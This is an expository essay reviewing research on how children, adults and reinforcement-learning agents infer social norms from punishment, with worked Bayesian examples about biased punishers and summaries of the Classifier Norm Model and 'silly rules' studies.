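People may enforce a norm to prove that their own compliance is sincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* by asking 52 students to taste three samples of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, one of which had vinegar added. The students believed that they were tasting with five other people, but a computer generated the others' answers. Four of these simulated tasters answered before the student. They praised the first sample and rated the second, which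 was identical, below the one with vinegar. The fifth answered after the student and gave the two identical samples the same high mark.

Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 conformed to the majority by rating the second sample below the first. All the students then graded the other tasters' ability. Those who had conformed graded the dissenter above the majority in private but below the majority in public. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

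Some of the 27 may have been sincere. Eleven students went against the majority and rated the second sample above the first, so people apparently can think they taste a difference between identical wines. The change between private and public grades is better evidence of false enforcement, because sincere conformists would have had no reason to prefer the dissenter in private.

A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately unintelligible essay that the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4 in private and 2.73 after hearing others praise it. In private, those who had praised it graded a critic of the essay about the same as its admirers, but in public they graded the critic lower.

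Both experiments concern opinions about quality, which are only loosely comparable to norms, and the students lost nothing by criticising others. Social pressure also failed in a pilot with 18 students, who rejected the majority's praise for the wine with vinegar. False enforcement may therefore require some uncertainty about whether the majority is right, or stronger pressure than a group of strangers can apply.

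*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) had earlier shown how false enforcement could spread through a population. In its simulation, 1,000 agents live on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few believers always comply with a norm and press others to comply when enough of their neighbours deviate. Everyone else privately opposes the norm, with a strength of conviction between 0 and 0.38.

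An opponent compares this conviction with the social pressure it faces. The pressure is the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing deviance. The opponent complies if the pressure exceeds its conviction, and also enforces the norm if the pressure exceeds its conviction plus 0.125, which represents the burden of enforcing. Suppose three of its eight neighbours enforce the norm and none enforces deviance, so the pressure is 0.375. An opponent with a conviction of 0.3 will comply but not enforce, because enforcing would require a pressure above 0.425. An opponent with a conviction of 0.2 will comply and enforce, which adds to the pressure on its own neighbours.

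Five believers in adjacent positions could start a cascade in which nearly everyone enforced the norm, but five scattered at random could not, nor could five in a population where everyone observed everyone else. Replacing more than about a tenth of the local ties with random ones also prevented cascades. Centola and colleagues call this "a sampling problem", because opponents who see only a few neighbours can greatly overestimate support for the norm.

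Early in a cascade, a newcomer could discover how little support the norm has by looking beyond one neighbourhood. Once the cascade is complete, nearly everyone enforces the norm everywhere, so observing more sanctions will only strengthen the newcomer's mistaken belief that people want the norm. It would need evidence of private opinions, such as anonymous answers.

The simulation also suggests that the frequency of sanctions is a poor measure of support. In one version, opponents who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. They no longer had to prove their sincerity and stopped pressing others. The remaining opponents then faced less pressure, and the norm collapsed. Two-thirds of the population eventually refused to comply, even though more agents believed in the norm than before. The researchers present the model as a thought experiment and know of no data that clearly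 favour its account of social pressure over the alternatives.

### Inferring the norm and the motive together

When an observer doesn't know why someone punishes, each sanction is evidence about both the norm and the punisher. Suppose the observer in the park wants to know whether a norm forbids chess. A fair punisher would sanction half of all chess games if the norm existed and 1% if it didn't. A partisan punisher sanctions rivals 30% of the time, whatever they do. The observer considers the two types of punisher equally likely, and every player it sees is a rival of the punisher.

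If the norm exists, the probability that a game draws a sanction is the average of 50% and 30%, or 40%. If it doesn't, the probability is the average of 1% and 30%, or 15.5%. One sanction therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 2.6. If the observer knew that the punisher was fair, the factor would be 50.

| What the observer sees | Factor if it assumes punishers are fair | Factor if it allows for partisans |
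|---|---|---|
| One game, sanctioned | 50 | 2.6 |
| Five games, all sanctioned by one punisher | About 310 million | 14 |
| Five games, each sanctioned by a different, independent punisher | About 310 million | 114 |
| Ten games, three of them sanctioned by one punisher | About 1,000 | 1.4 |

Five sanctions from one punisher are worth less than five from independent punishers because they depend on the same unknown motive. If that one punisher is a partisan, all five are worthless. To get the factor of 14, the observer averages over the two types after considering all five sanctions together:

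(0.5⁵ + 0.3⁵) / (0.01⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 14

If the observer instead multiplied 2.6 by itself five times, it would be treating the punisher as a new person each time.

The last row of the table shows how more data can strengthen belief in a false norm. If the punisher is a partisan and chess is allowed, an observer that assumes fairness will roughly double its odds that chess is forbidden, on average, with each new game. After 30 sanctions in 100 games, it will be almost certain that chess is forbidden. An observer that allows for partisans will have learned a lot about the punisher but almost nothing about chess, since 30 sanctions are what it would expect from a partisan and far too few for a fair punisher enforcing a ban.

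If the observer already knows that chess is allowed, one sanction raises the probability that the punisher is a partisan from 50% to 97%. If it knows that chess is forbidden, the same sanction lowers the probability from 50% to about 38%.

Radkani and Saxe (2023) found in *What people learn from punishment* that people reason in a similar way. They gave 100 American adults stories about invented societies, in which an authority could respond to an unfamiliar act with no, mild or harsh punishment. Some stories described the authority as just or unjust, and others described the act as harmless, annoying or seriously harmful. Participants rated the act and the authority before and after learning of each response.

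When participants thought the authority was just, they rated the act about 1.7 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if it went unpunished. When they thought the authority was unjust, the difference was only about 0.8 points. They also rated an authority who punished a seriously harmful act 2.4 points more committed to justice than one who left it unpunished, but rated an authority who punished a harmless act about 1.2 points less committed.

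Radkani and Saxe explain these judgements with a model of how the authority chooses. Leaving out a scaling constant, the value of a punishment *p* to the authority is:

U(*p*) = α<sub>justice</sub> × U<sub>justice</sub>(*p*) + α<sub>target</sub> × U<sub>target</sub>(*p*)

The first term is highest when the severity of the punishment matches the wrongness of the act. The second is the harm to the target, which is more negative for harsher punishments. The weights α represent the authority's motives. An authority with a high weight on justice tries to make the punishment fit the act, and one with a negative weight on the target's welfare prefers harsh punishment whatever the act was. The authority usually picks the option with the highest value but sometimes picks another. The onlooker sees the choice and uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the act and the two weights together.

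The partisan in the park corresponds to an authority with a negative weight on the target. The 2023 model leaves out a third consideration, what the authority itself gains or loses by punishing, because the authorities in the stories lost little by it. The model would need that term to describe the warden who sells sandwiches.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) developed this work in a longer article of the same name, *What people learn from punishment*, which covers three preregistered experiments with 1,254 people. Participants also rated the authority's selfishness and its bias for or against the target, according to MIT's news account of the study, *Learning from punishment*. Their prior beliefs about authorities and their interpretations of punishment both varied with how authoritarian their own views were. The model predicted that seeing an authority punish someone could entrench these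 differences and increase polarisation.

In the chess example, a single sanction can lead two observers to different beliefs even though both reason correctly. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance that chess is forbidden, but one is 90% sure that the punisher is fair and the other is 90% sure that the punisher is a partisan. After seeing the same sanction, the first thinks there is about a 92% chance that chess is forbidden, and the second thinks there is about a 54% chance.

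### Discounting, comparing and watching the bystanders

One remedy is to keep a record for each punisher and give less weight to sanctions from those who seem biased. This works when the observer sees the same people punish often and sees others punish too, but it fails when all the punishers belong to one faction. If five punishers are either all fair or all partisan, their five sanctions multiply the odds of the norm by 14, the same as five sanctions from one person. An observer that doesn't know about the faction will treat the punishers as independent and multiply the odds by 114, overestimating the evidence by a factor of eight.

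Punishers may also try to look fair. In *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022) argue that people choose punishments partly for what observers will infer about their motives. A partisan who understands this can wait to punish a rival until the rival breaks a real norm, or occasionally punish a friend. These sanctions are better evidence about norms, but because they look fair, an observer may trust the partisan's later sanctions too much.

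The observer can also compare targets. Suppose five of the punisher's friends play chess too, and nobody sanctions them. If partisans never punish their friends, the factor given by five sanctioned games falls from 14 to 1.4. When all the players are rivals, the observer can instead compare how often different actions are sanctioned. If rivals get shouted at as often for feeding ducks as for playing chess, chess is probably not the reason for the shouting.

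Neither comparison works if the rivals do nothing but play chess and nobody else plays. Comparing targets can also lead the observer to reject a real norm. If chess is forbidden but the punisher enforces the ban only against rivals, the observer may see friends play unpunished and wrongly conclude that chess is allowed. A norm may also apply only to some people, such as a rule that park staff must not play chess on duty.

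Bystanders provide evidence that doesn't depend on the punisher's word. The norm seems more likely to be real if other visitors join in the rebuke, and less likely if they defend the chess player. But the experiments on false enforcement show that people may support a sanction in public and disagree with it in private. They may also resist a legitimate sanction, as some players in the contribution game appear to have done when they took revenge. In the model of unpopular norms, some opponents resist at first and later enforce the norm themselves, so objections early in a cascade are better evidence of private opinion than unanimity at the end.

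Onlookers don't easily recognise false enforcement. In a third experiment by Willer and colleagues, 45 students guessed how highly someone who had publicly praised the unintelligible essay privately rated it. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if that person had also given a critic of the essay a low mark and 6.31 if not, so enforcement made the praise seem more sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences are often quite sensitive to an enforcer's ulterior motive, and that whether they suspect one depends on the context. An observer should therefore look for situations in which bystanders gain nothing by seeming loyal, such as a private conversation or an anonymous vote.

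### When only power enforces a rule

Better inference can't settle whether the café owner's ban on sandwiches is a norm. Suppose the observer knows that the warden fines everyone who brings a sandwich, that he does it to sell more food, and that no visitor supports the rule. The rule would still be a norm under some researchers' definitions and not under others.

On one view, a rule that people obey only to avoid punishment is not a norm, because a norm requires some agreement among the people it governs. The sociologist Christine Horne, whom Willer and colleagues cite, defines norms as rules that have at least some consensus behind them and that people enforce through social sanctions. Herrmann and colleagues describe social norms as widely shared views about acceptable behaviour. By these definitions, visitors who leave their sandwiches at home are only avoiding a fine, as they might avoid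 a street where thieves operate. This view distinguishes norms from threats, but it would exclude any rule that a powerful minority imposes on everyone else, however long the rule lasts.

The other view is that power is a common source of norms. Conflict theorists, who explain social rules by conflict between groups, hold that norms protect the interests of the dominant group. Marx and Engels described a society's prevailing norms as the ideas of its ruling class. On this view, the warden's motive explains why the norm exists, but it is still a norm. A newcomer also has a practical reason to learn the rule, since the fine is the same whether or not anyone agrees with the rule.

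If a norm is a rule that members expect one another to follow, the ban on sandwiches isn't a norm while only the warden objects to them. It becomes one if visitors begin to expect compliance from each other and rebuke those who break it, even if only to seem loyal. The observer could check by watching the park while the warden is away. If people eat sandwiches and nobody minds, the rule depended on the warden, but if visitors still scold one another, it has become a norm. This matches the simulation, where opponents of the rule would go on enforcing it even if the original believers left.

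## How children and adults learn norms by watching punishment and protest

A visitor who stops bringing sandwiches after seeing the warden fine someone may have learned a norm or may only have learned to avoid the warden. In either case, the visitor behaves the same way while the warden is around. Psychologists who study learning from punishment face this problem. They can measure what learners believe about an act, whether they avoid it, or whether they avoid it only when a punisher is watching.

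In the basic case, a person sees an act and someone's reaction to it, often hears a reason, and infers a rule that applies to other people too. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on child development, gives the example of a caregiver who reacts strongly when one child hits another. Children can use such reactions to learn what their culture considers right. The review argues that children bring empathy and some grasp of norms to what they see, so this learning isn't simple conditioning.

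### Fear of a reaction or belief in a rule

Infants learn from anger directed at somebody else. In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) had 18-month-olds watch an adult do something with an object while a second adult responded either angrily or neutrally. The second adult then became calm, and the infant got the object. Infants who had seen the anger were more hesitant to play with the object when the previously angry adult could see them, but not when she was absent or had turned her back.

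These infants expected that a reaction to someone else's act might also follow their own. But they seem to have learned how one person would behave, like a visitor who eats sandwiches whenever the warden is away. They may still have had some idea of a rule, since adults also break rules they believe in when nobody is looking. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, found that children of this age correct people who depart from an action the children have learned, which is some evidence that they expect others to conform.

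Even younger infants have expectations about who will meet with disapproval. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured pupil dilation, a sign of surprise, in 11-month-olds. The infants were surprised when others disapproved of and excluded someone who behaved like everyone else, or approved of and included someone who behaved differently. This expectation can help an observer identify norms, because the observer will look for what the sanctioned person did differently. It would mislead the observer in a park where most people litter, because the offence there is common behaviour.

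### Children who correct a puppet

Older children can show that they think a rule applies to others by objecting when someone breaks it. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested this with a puppet called Max. In one game, an adult showed the child two ways to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board, pushing it with a bat or tilting the board. In the main condition, she called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as a mistake. In the control condition, she presented both actions as equally good. Max then returned and tilted the board, after announcing in the main condition that he was going to dax.

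The 24 three-year-olds objected in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", more often when the action was a mistake than when it wasn't. The 24 two-year-olds also objected more to mistakes, but mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!", which may express only a preference. But Max did the same thing in both conditions, so a dislike of tilting can't explain why the children objected more when it was a mistake.

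In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds all learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would play too or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built. The children protested far more when he had said he would play, so they understood that the rule applied only to players. The Prohibition Norm Identification (PNI) algorithm would miss this distinction, because its episodes list an agent's acts but not the activity the agent has agreed to join.

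These experiments show that young children enforce norms, but not that they can infer them from sanctions, because an adult had taught them the game before Max arrived. A newcomer listening to the children might infer a general rule from "It does not go like this!", while "Take the stick!" could be one child's wish. Silence is harder to interpret. Children who had rarely intervened in the warm-up tasks also protested less later, and Rakoczy and colleagues suspect that some noticed the mistake but were too shy to object. Children also sanction transgressors in less visible ways. According to Vaish et al. (2016), children aged three to five avoid helping them and give them fewer resources.

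*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules defining a game aren't social norms, so studies like these provide limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. Someone who tilts the board is failing to dax, not misbehaving. The objection is fair, but Max had said he would dax, and people expect one another to play the game they have agreed to play.

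### Inferring a norm from a single act

Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm when nobody has taught or enforced one. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 children each. In one task, an adult pulled a branch and a piece of bark out of a trash bag, laughed, and used the branch to drag the bark towards her. Some children saw her do this deliberately for their benefit. Others saw a stranger at the next table do it, either deliberately or by accident. A puppet then moved the bark slightly differently, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected. Each child had four such trials.

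| How the adult performed the act | Average trials with a protest, objects from her own bag | Average trials with a protest, junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, while the child happened to be watching | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The children protested significantly more after a deliberate act than after an accident. Whether the adult had performed the act for them made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who readily see norms that don't exist.

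This tendency probably helps children learn real conventions quickly, since many conventions look just as arbitrary as dragging bark with a branch. But it also leads them to infer many norms that don't exist, as Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomer did.

The evidence is fairly modest. Each condition had only 16 children, and even after the deliberate acts with junk, the children objected in fewer than one in four trials. If the kind of act made no difference, each experiment would produce a result this strong about once in 40 attempts.

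*Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that the children may not have inferred a norm. They may have found the unfamiliar action unpleasantly surprising and tried to bring back the familiar one. Children have also learned that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words", which get other people to change what they are doing. The article proposes testing this by making the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar.

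The accidental condition is already a partial test of this. Those children had also seen the adult's action once and the puppet's action never, yet they hardly protested. However, they may have paid less attention to an accident, or not expected anyone to repeat it. Surprise is a better explanation for the building game, because a puppet that says it will play and then builds is behaving unexpectedly. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much protest can reveal about children's understanding of norms.

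### Watching someone else's rebuke

*From imitation to implementation* reports the experiment closest to the newcomer's problem. Of 120 two- and three-year-olds, some saw an adult enforce a norm after the child's own mistake or someone else's, and others saw only a demonstration of the action. Children of both ages protested more against the sanctioned action if they had seen the adult enforce the norm, regardless of whose mistake the adult had corrected. The language models in *NormGym*, by contrast, learned less from sanctions on others than from sanctions on themselves.

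Two-year-olds objected only to the action the adult had sanctioned, as if they had learned a prohibition on that one act. Three-year-olds also objected to a new action that didn't match the norm, as if they had learned an obligation to do things the right way. PNI would identify only the prohibition, as the two-year-olds seemed to, because it can only propose acts that came before a sanction.

The three-year-olds may have learned this wider rule from the demonstration rather than the rebuke, since many of them protested without having seen any enforcement. The two-year-olds rarely protested unless they had seen enforcement, so the rebuke made more difference to them. But they may have copied the adult's protest without believing in a rule. To test this, researchers could leave each child alone with the objects and see whether the child avoids the rebuked action.

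By the age of four, children no longer copy every punishment they see. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, an adult demonstrated a punishment in a pretend world of dolls, and children then acted out punishments themselves. They strongly tended to imitate the adult faithfully, but when the adult punished a doll that had not behaved antisocially, they usually punished the antisocial doll instead. Their moral beliefs kept them from copying a misleading sanction. They would not be able to reject a mistaken rebuke about the made-up game of daxing in the same way, because they have no prior view of how to dax.

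Children may also give sanctions less weight than other evidence. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* separates what most members of a group do from what they approve of, and finds that what the group does influences young children more. If most visitors to a park littered but frowned at others who did, a young child might well litter too.

When punishment changes children's behaviour, they haven't necessarily learned a norm. In *Third-party punishment promotes fairness in children*, Martin, Martin and McAuliffe (2021) raise two possible explanations for why punishment makes children fairer. It may give them direct feedback about how to behave, or it may make them worry about their reputation. A child who shares only to protect their reputation may stop when nobody is looking, so counting fair choices made in public can't distinguish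 between these explanations.

### What adults conclude from a punishment

Researchers can ask adults directly what they believe. The 2025 experiments that Radkani and Saxe ran with Tenenbaum used stories like those in their 2023 study. In one story, an authority caught someone "daxing" and could take away all, half or none of that person's "jats".

In the first experiment, with 358 participants, harsh punishment made an act seem more wrong than mild punishment did. When participants believed that the authority cared about justice, the difference in perceived wrongness between harsh and mild punishment was about half as large as the difference between punishing and doing nothing. The severity of a sanction is therefore evidence of how serious the violation was. PNI and the Bayesian method of Cranefield and colleagues do not use this evidence, because they record only whether a sanction occurred.

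Prior knowledge reduced the effect of punishment. Participants who had read that the act was harmless changed their view of it less than a quarter as much as those who trusted the authority and knew nothing about the act. In a second experiment with 535 people, participants learned more about the act when the authority punished an ally or let a competitor off than when it did what they expected. So if a rival watches someone play chess in the park and says nothing, that would be good evidence that chess is allowed.

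Repeated punishment brought some people into agreement but not others. In a further experiment, participants saw the authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but believed the authority was just, and they ended up agreeing with 57 people who had read from the start that daxing was harmful. A third group of 56 had read that it was harmless. After the four punishments, they still rated daxing about two points less wrong on a seven-point scale than the group who had read that it was harmful, and they thought the authority cared less about justice, by about 1.7 points.

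All these experiments measured beliefs about fictional societies, and the participants themselves couldn't gain anything by daxing or lose any jats. So the results don't show whether people who came to think an act was wrong would avoid it when tempted.

Adults also use punishment as evidence about an act's effects. Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, found that the message adults take from punishment is particularly tied to inferences of harm. Someone who sees the warden fine a visitor for picking mushrooms might conclude that the mushrooms are poisonous and avoid them everywhere, even if the real reason for the fine is that they are rare in this park. They would obey the warden's rule but might not report others for breaking it.

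When people know the purpose of a rule, they can predict exceptions they have never seen. In one of Bregant's studies, children heard about a teacher's rule and saw that breaking it could get the books dirty. They were more lenient towards a rule-breaker whose action didn't undermine the rule's purpose. A mining algorithm given only the rule would need several examples of harmless violations going unpunished to learn such an exception.

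People can also learn how to punish by watching others. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies metanorms, the norms for reacting to violations. It describes earlier work showing that people change how they punish unfairness after observing someone else's preference, and extends this to general patterns of enforcement that people could apply to violations they have not yet witnessed. This gives an observer another reason not to treat punishers as independent, even when they belong to no faction.

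### Why people need fewer cases

In the worked example of PNI, the observer could not tell from ten sanctions whether the offence was eating or littering, but a person watching the park might find out from one. Suppose a visitor eats, drops a wrapper and walks on, and the onlooker considers each of the three acts equally likely to be the offence. A bystander then shouts and points at the wrapper. If, to use invented figures, punishers point at a wrapper 90% of the time when littering is the offence and 5% of the time when it isn't, the probability that littering is the offence rises from a third to 90%.

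Much of this advantage comes from what people observe rather than from how they reason. PNI's event record leaves out the pointing, the tone of voice, the words and whether the wrapper fell by accident. A designer could improve almost any of the algorithms by adding these to the record. Other advantages are harder to copy, such as knowing that people dislike rubbish in parks but rarely object to picnics.

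The same shortcuts explain some human errors. Children invent rules because they assume that deliberate acts follow norms, and adults with strong prior beliefs can fail to learn a norm from repeated punishment. An observer that waits for more cases learns more slowly but can avoid some of these mistakes.

### How far the findings generalise

The children in both the puppet study and the single-act experiments attended urban daycare centres in Germany. *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Children's Third-Party Punishment* notes that most earlier samples in research on how children punish came from English-speaking North America or north-western Europe. Its participants were 123 children aged five to 11 in Colombia and Spain.

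In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested 535 children aged five to 15 in six countries, including Canada and India. In all six, some children gave up something of their own to punish unfair sharing. Children in many societies also correct peers who break the rules of a game, but how often they do so and how they phrase it vary, so a traveller used to blunt objections could miss a polite one. These studies are about how children enforce norms, so they are weaker evidence that children everywhere learn norms from sanctions in the same way.

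Children's motives affect how much their sanctions reveal about norms. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice*, a recent review, argues that moral concern explains costly punishment in early childhood better than strategy does, since young children punish even when they have nothing to gain. If so, a young child's rebuke should be less likely than an adult's to be an attempt to gain status, though it may still enforce a rule the child has made up.

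Children don't always respond to a violation with punishment. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The development and motivations of children's third-party intervention preference*, gave children in China a choice of responses after someone broke a norm of group cooperation. Of 18 four-year-olds, 11 chose to give a reward, six chose to punish and one did nothing. Among the five-year-olds, eight chose to punish and five chose to give a reward. The groups are too small to establish a change with age, but an observer that recorded only punishments would have missed most of the four-year-olds' responses.

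## Training AI agents on a society's public sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, by Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, presents an agent called the Classifier Norm Model. The agent learns from everyone's sanctions what its group disapproves of, and earns a reward for sanctioning the same conduct itself. Like children who correct a puppet, it both learns a norm and enforces it. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. Unlike the observers in the park and the restaurant, who punished no one, each agent here adds its own sanctions to the evidence from which the others learn.

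### How the Classifier Norm Model works

The model assumes that all sanctions are public. Whenever one agent is in range to punish another, every agent receives a record of what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a database that cars share. A self-driving car in a new city could learn local driving customs from recorded honks. Companies could share these records without revealing the rewards they built into their agents.

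Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that takes an image of the scene just before the potential punisher acts. Its output, Ψ(*c*), is the estimated probability that scene *c* leads to a punishment. Let *z* be 1 if the agent punished and 0 if it didn't. Over *M* recorded encounters, training reduces this loss:

L = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

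The loss is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the punishments that happened and a low one to those that didn't.

Punishments are rare, so the researchers sample 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments from each batch and give the two groups equal weight. This changes what the output means. Suppose agents meet equal numbers of red-berry and blue-berry planters, and punish 3% of the first and 2% of the second. A well-trained classifier would output 0.03 for red and 0.02 for blue with the formula above, but about 0.55 and 0.44 with equal weights. Any scene that draws punishment more often than average therefore scores above 0.5, even if most agents don't punish it. This lets the classifier detect a rarely enforced norm, but it can also mistake a small accidental difference for one.

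An agent that punishes somebody then gains an extra reward α if its own classifier's output for the scene is at least 0.5, and loses β if the output is lower. Not punishing leaves the reward unchanged. In the first of two test games, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, while a berry is worth one or two points.

An agent earns the extra reward only for punishing, not for obeying the norm, and its classifier assesses the agents in front of it rather than its own conduct. It learns to comply by trial and error, because being punished lowers its reward.

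### Results in two games

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see who has been planting. In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, the agents face a similar choice between two kinds of pollution to clean, and apples grow well only if the group concentrates on one.

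Agents punish each other with a beam that freezes its target for 25 time steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes ten points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Agents can also use the beam to drive a rival away from food, so some of the recorded sanctions do not enforce a norm.

The researchers compared their agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the extra reward, in 20 runs of the first game and 10 of the second. With the Classifier Norm Model, the most common berry colour filled more than half of the sites on average. The group's total reward rose in both games, even after subtracting the reward agents lost when punished. The agents punished about as often as before in the first game and more often in the second, so the gain came from a change in whom they punished. Results varied widely between runs.

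In the second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed still did better than the comparison agents, but earned less than agents with access to a public record of every sanction.

### How the loop creates a norm

At the start of training, the agents act at random and no conduct is right or wrong. Suppose they happen to punish red planters slightly more than blue planters, as in the example above. Each classifier now scores red above 0.5, so agents gain by punishing red planters and lose by punishing blue ones. The next batch of records shows a larger gap, which moves the classifiers' scores further from 0.5, and red planters start to switch colors. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Oldenburg and Tan's learners also created rules by wrongly assuming that they already shared some, but here the agents also punish those who break the supposed rule.

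When agents learn from public sanctions and then punish others, they add to the record they learn from. This feedback loop helps a group that needs to agree on something, but it makes the sanctions poor evidence of any earlier norm. A single agent in a large human community would add few sanctions to the record, but a thousand copies of it in a small online forum could turn an accident into a rule and then cite their own punishments as evidence for it.

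The rule may also be bad. In Allelopathic Harvest, some groups settled on blue berries, which every agent likes less than either red or green. This can happen if agents plant a lot of blue early and punish those who don't plant at all. If an agent then tries to switch the group to red, the others are likely to punish it, whatever they would prefer. Neither the classifier's loss nor the extra reward depends on whether the norm benefits anyone. The researchers accept that in some games their model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as realistic in a model of human society, but it is a serious defect in an agent meant to act among people.

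The classifiers also had to stop learning after 50 or 100 million time steps. When they kept learning in the second game, the group's reward rose early and then declined. This may be because once agents stop breaking a norm, the records contain no more violations and the classifier loses its ability to recognize them, much as the restaurant agents forgot the tipping norm when sanctions stopped. A classifier that has stopped learning retains the norm, but it can't adapt if the group changes it.

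### Why trivial rules can be informative

Communities enforce many rules, such as dress codes, that people can break without directly harming anyone. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules" but stresses that they can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. The men keep their arrows warm in smoke, use only dark feathers, and make far more arrows than they need. On nine trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly would probably drop most of these practices. But the Awá mock the one man who makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. The mockery shows that using dark feathers is a norm as well as a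 habit.

The researchers argue that enforcing silly rules lets members see whether their group enforces its rules in general. In their model, 100 agents repeatedly meet in pairs. At each meeting, one agent is the potential victim and the other is a bystander, and an outsider breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point when the outsider complies and loses one when the outsider breaks it. A silly rule doesn't affect the victim's points. Everyone knows the rules, but nobody knows what share of the group are punishers. If agents lose no points in other ways, they benefit from membership only when more than half the group are punishers. They can leave at any time but can't return.

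An agent estimates the share of punishers as *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* is the number of punishers it has met plus a starting value, and *β* is the same for non-punishers. The starting values represent the agent's earlier beliefs. (This *α* is unrelated to the reward in the Classifier Norm Model.) If *α* starts at 30 and *β* at 20, meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only from 60% to 59%. If they start at 1.2 and 0.8, the same meeting lowers it from 60% to 40%, which may be low enough to make leaving sensible.

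Silly rules give uncertain agents more to go on. The density of silly rules is the share of meetings that involve one, and the researchers add these meetings without reducing the number of important ones. At a density of 0.9, an agent sees about nine silly rules tested for every important one, and risks nothing as a victim while it watches. They simulated 1,000 groups in each of three situations:

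| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting values | What happened at high density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 and 20 | Groups shrank and collapsed more often if punishing was costly |
| Members lose confidence for no reason | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | About 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average; groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members |
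| Punishers become a minority | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Most groups collapsed within a few time steps, much sooner than groups with fewer silly rules |

A quick collapse counts as a success in the last case, because membership now does more harm than good.

The results in the last two rows hold only if punishers lose few points to silly rules. Punishers give up a small number of points at each meeting to signal that they will punish. If they give up 0.02 points per meeting and the density is 0.9, a punisher loses up to 0.2 points for every important meeting. In a group with 60% punishers, an agent gains only 0.1 points on average from an important meeting, since it is the victim half the time. When signaling took 0.02 points per meeting, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly even though nothing else was wrong.

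The Bayesian method of Cranefield and colleagues needs an enforcement rate, which newcomers usually don't know. Under the model, a newcomer could estimate it by watching how people respond to trivial violations. But the model assumes that a punisher enforces every rule. In a community that is strict about clothing and lax about fraud, a newcomer who judged enforcement by the dress code would feel safer than it should.

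### The harmless berry

Silly rules may also give agents practice at enforcement. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), using a game where eight agents at a time gather berries worth four points each. The study appeared in a journal the next year as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

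One kind of berry is poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only one point to that agent. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which kind is poisonous. Agents can punish each other, and normally the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If a berry is taboo, however, the other agents see any agent that eats it change colour, and whoever punishes this marked agent earns 15 points.

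The experiment compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a taboo first became better at punishing marked agents, then began to avoid the taboo berry. Agents with two taboos learned this sooner and spent less time poisoned. Late in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though two kinds were taboo instead of one.

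The effect on total reward was weaker. Groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one in three of ten periods, all in the middle of training, and only two of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Enforcing a pointless rule itself reduces the group's total reward, by 20 points for each punishment of a marked agent.

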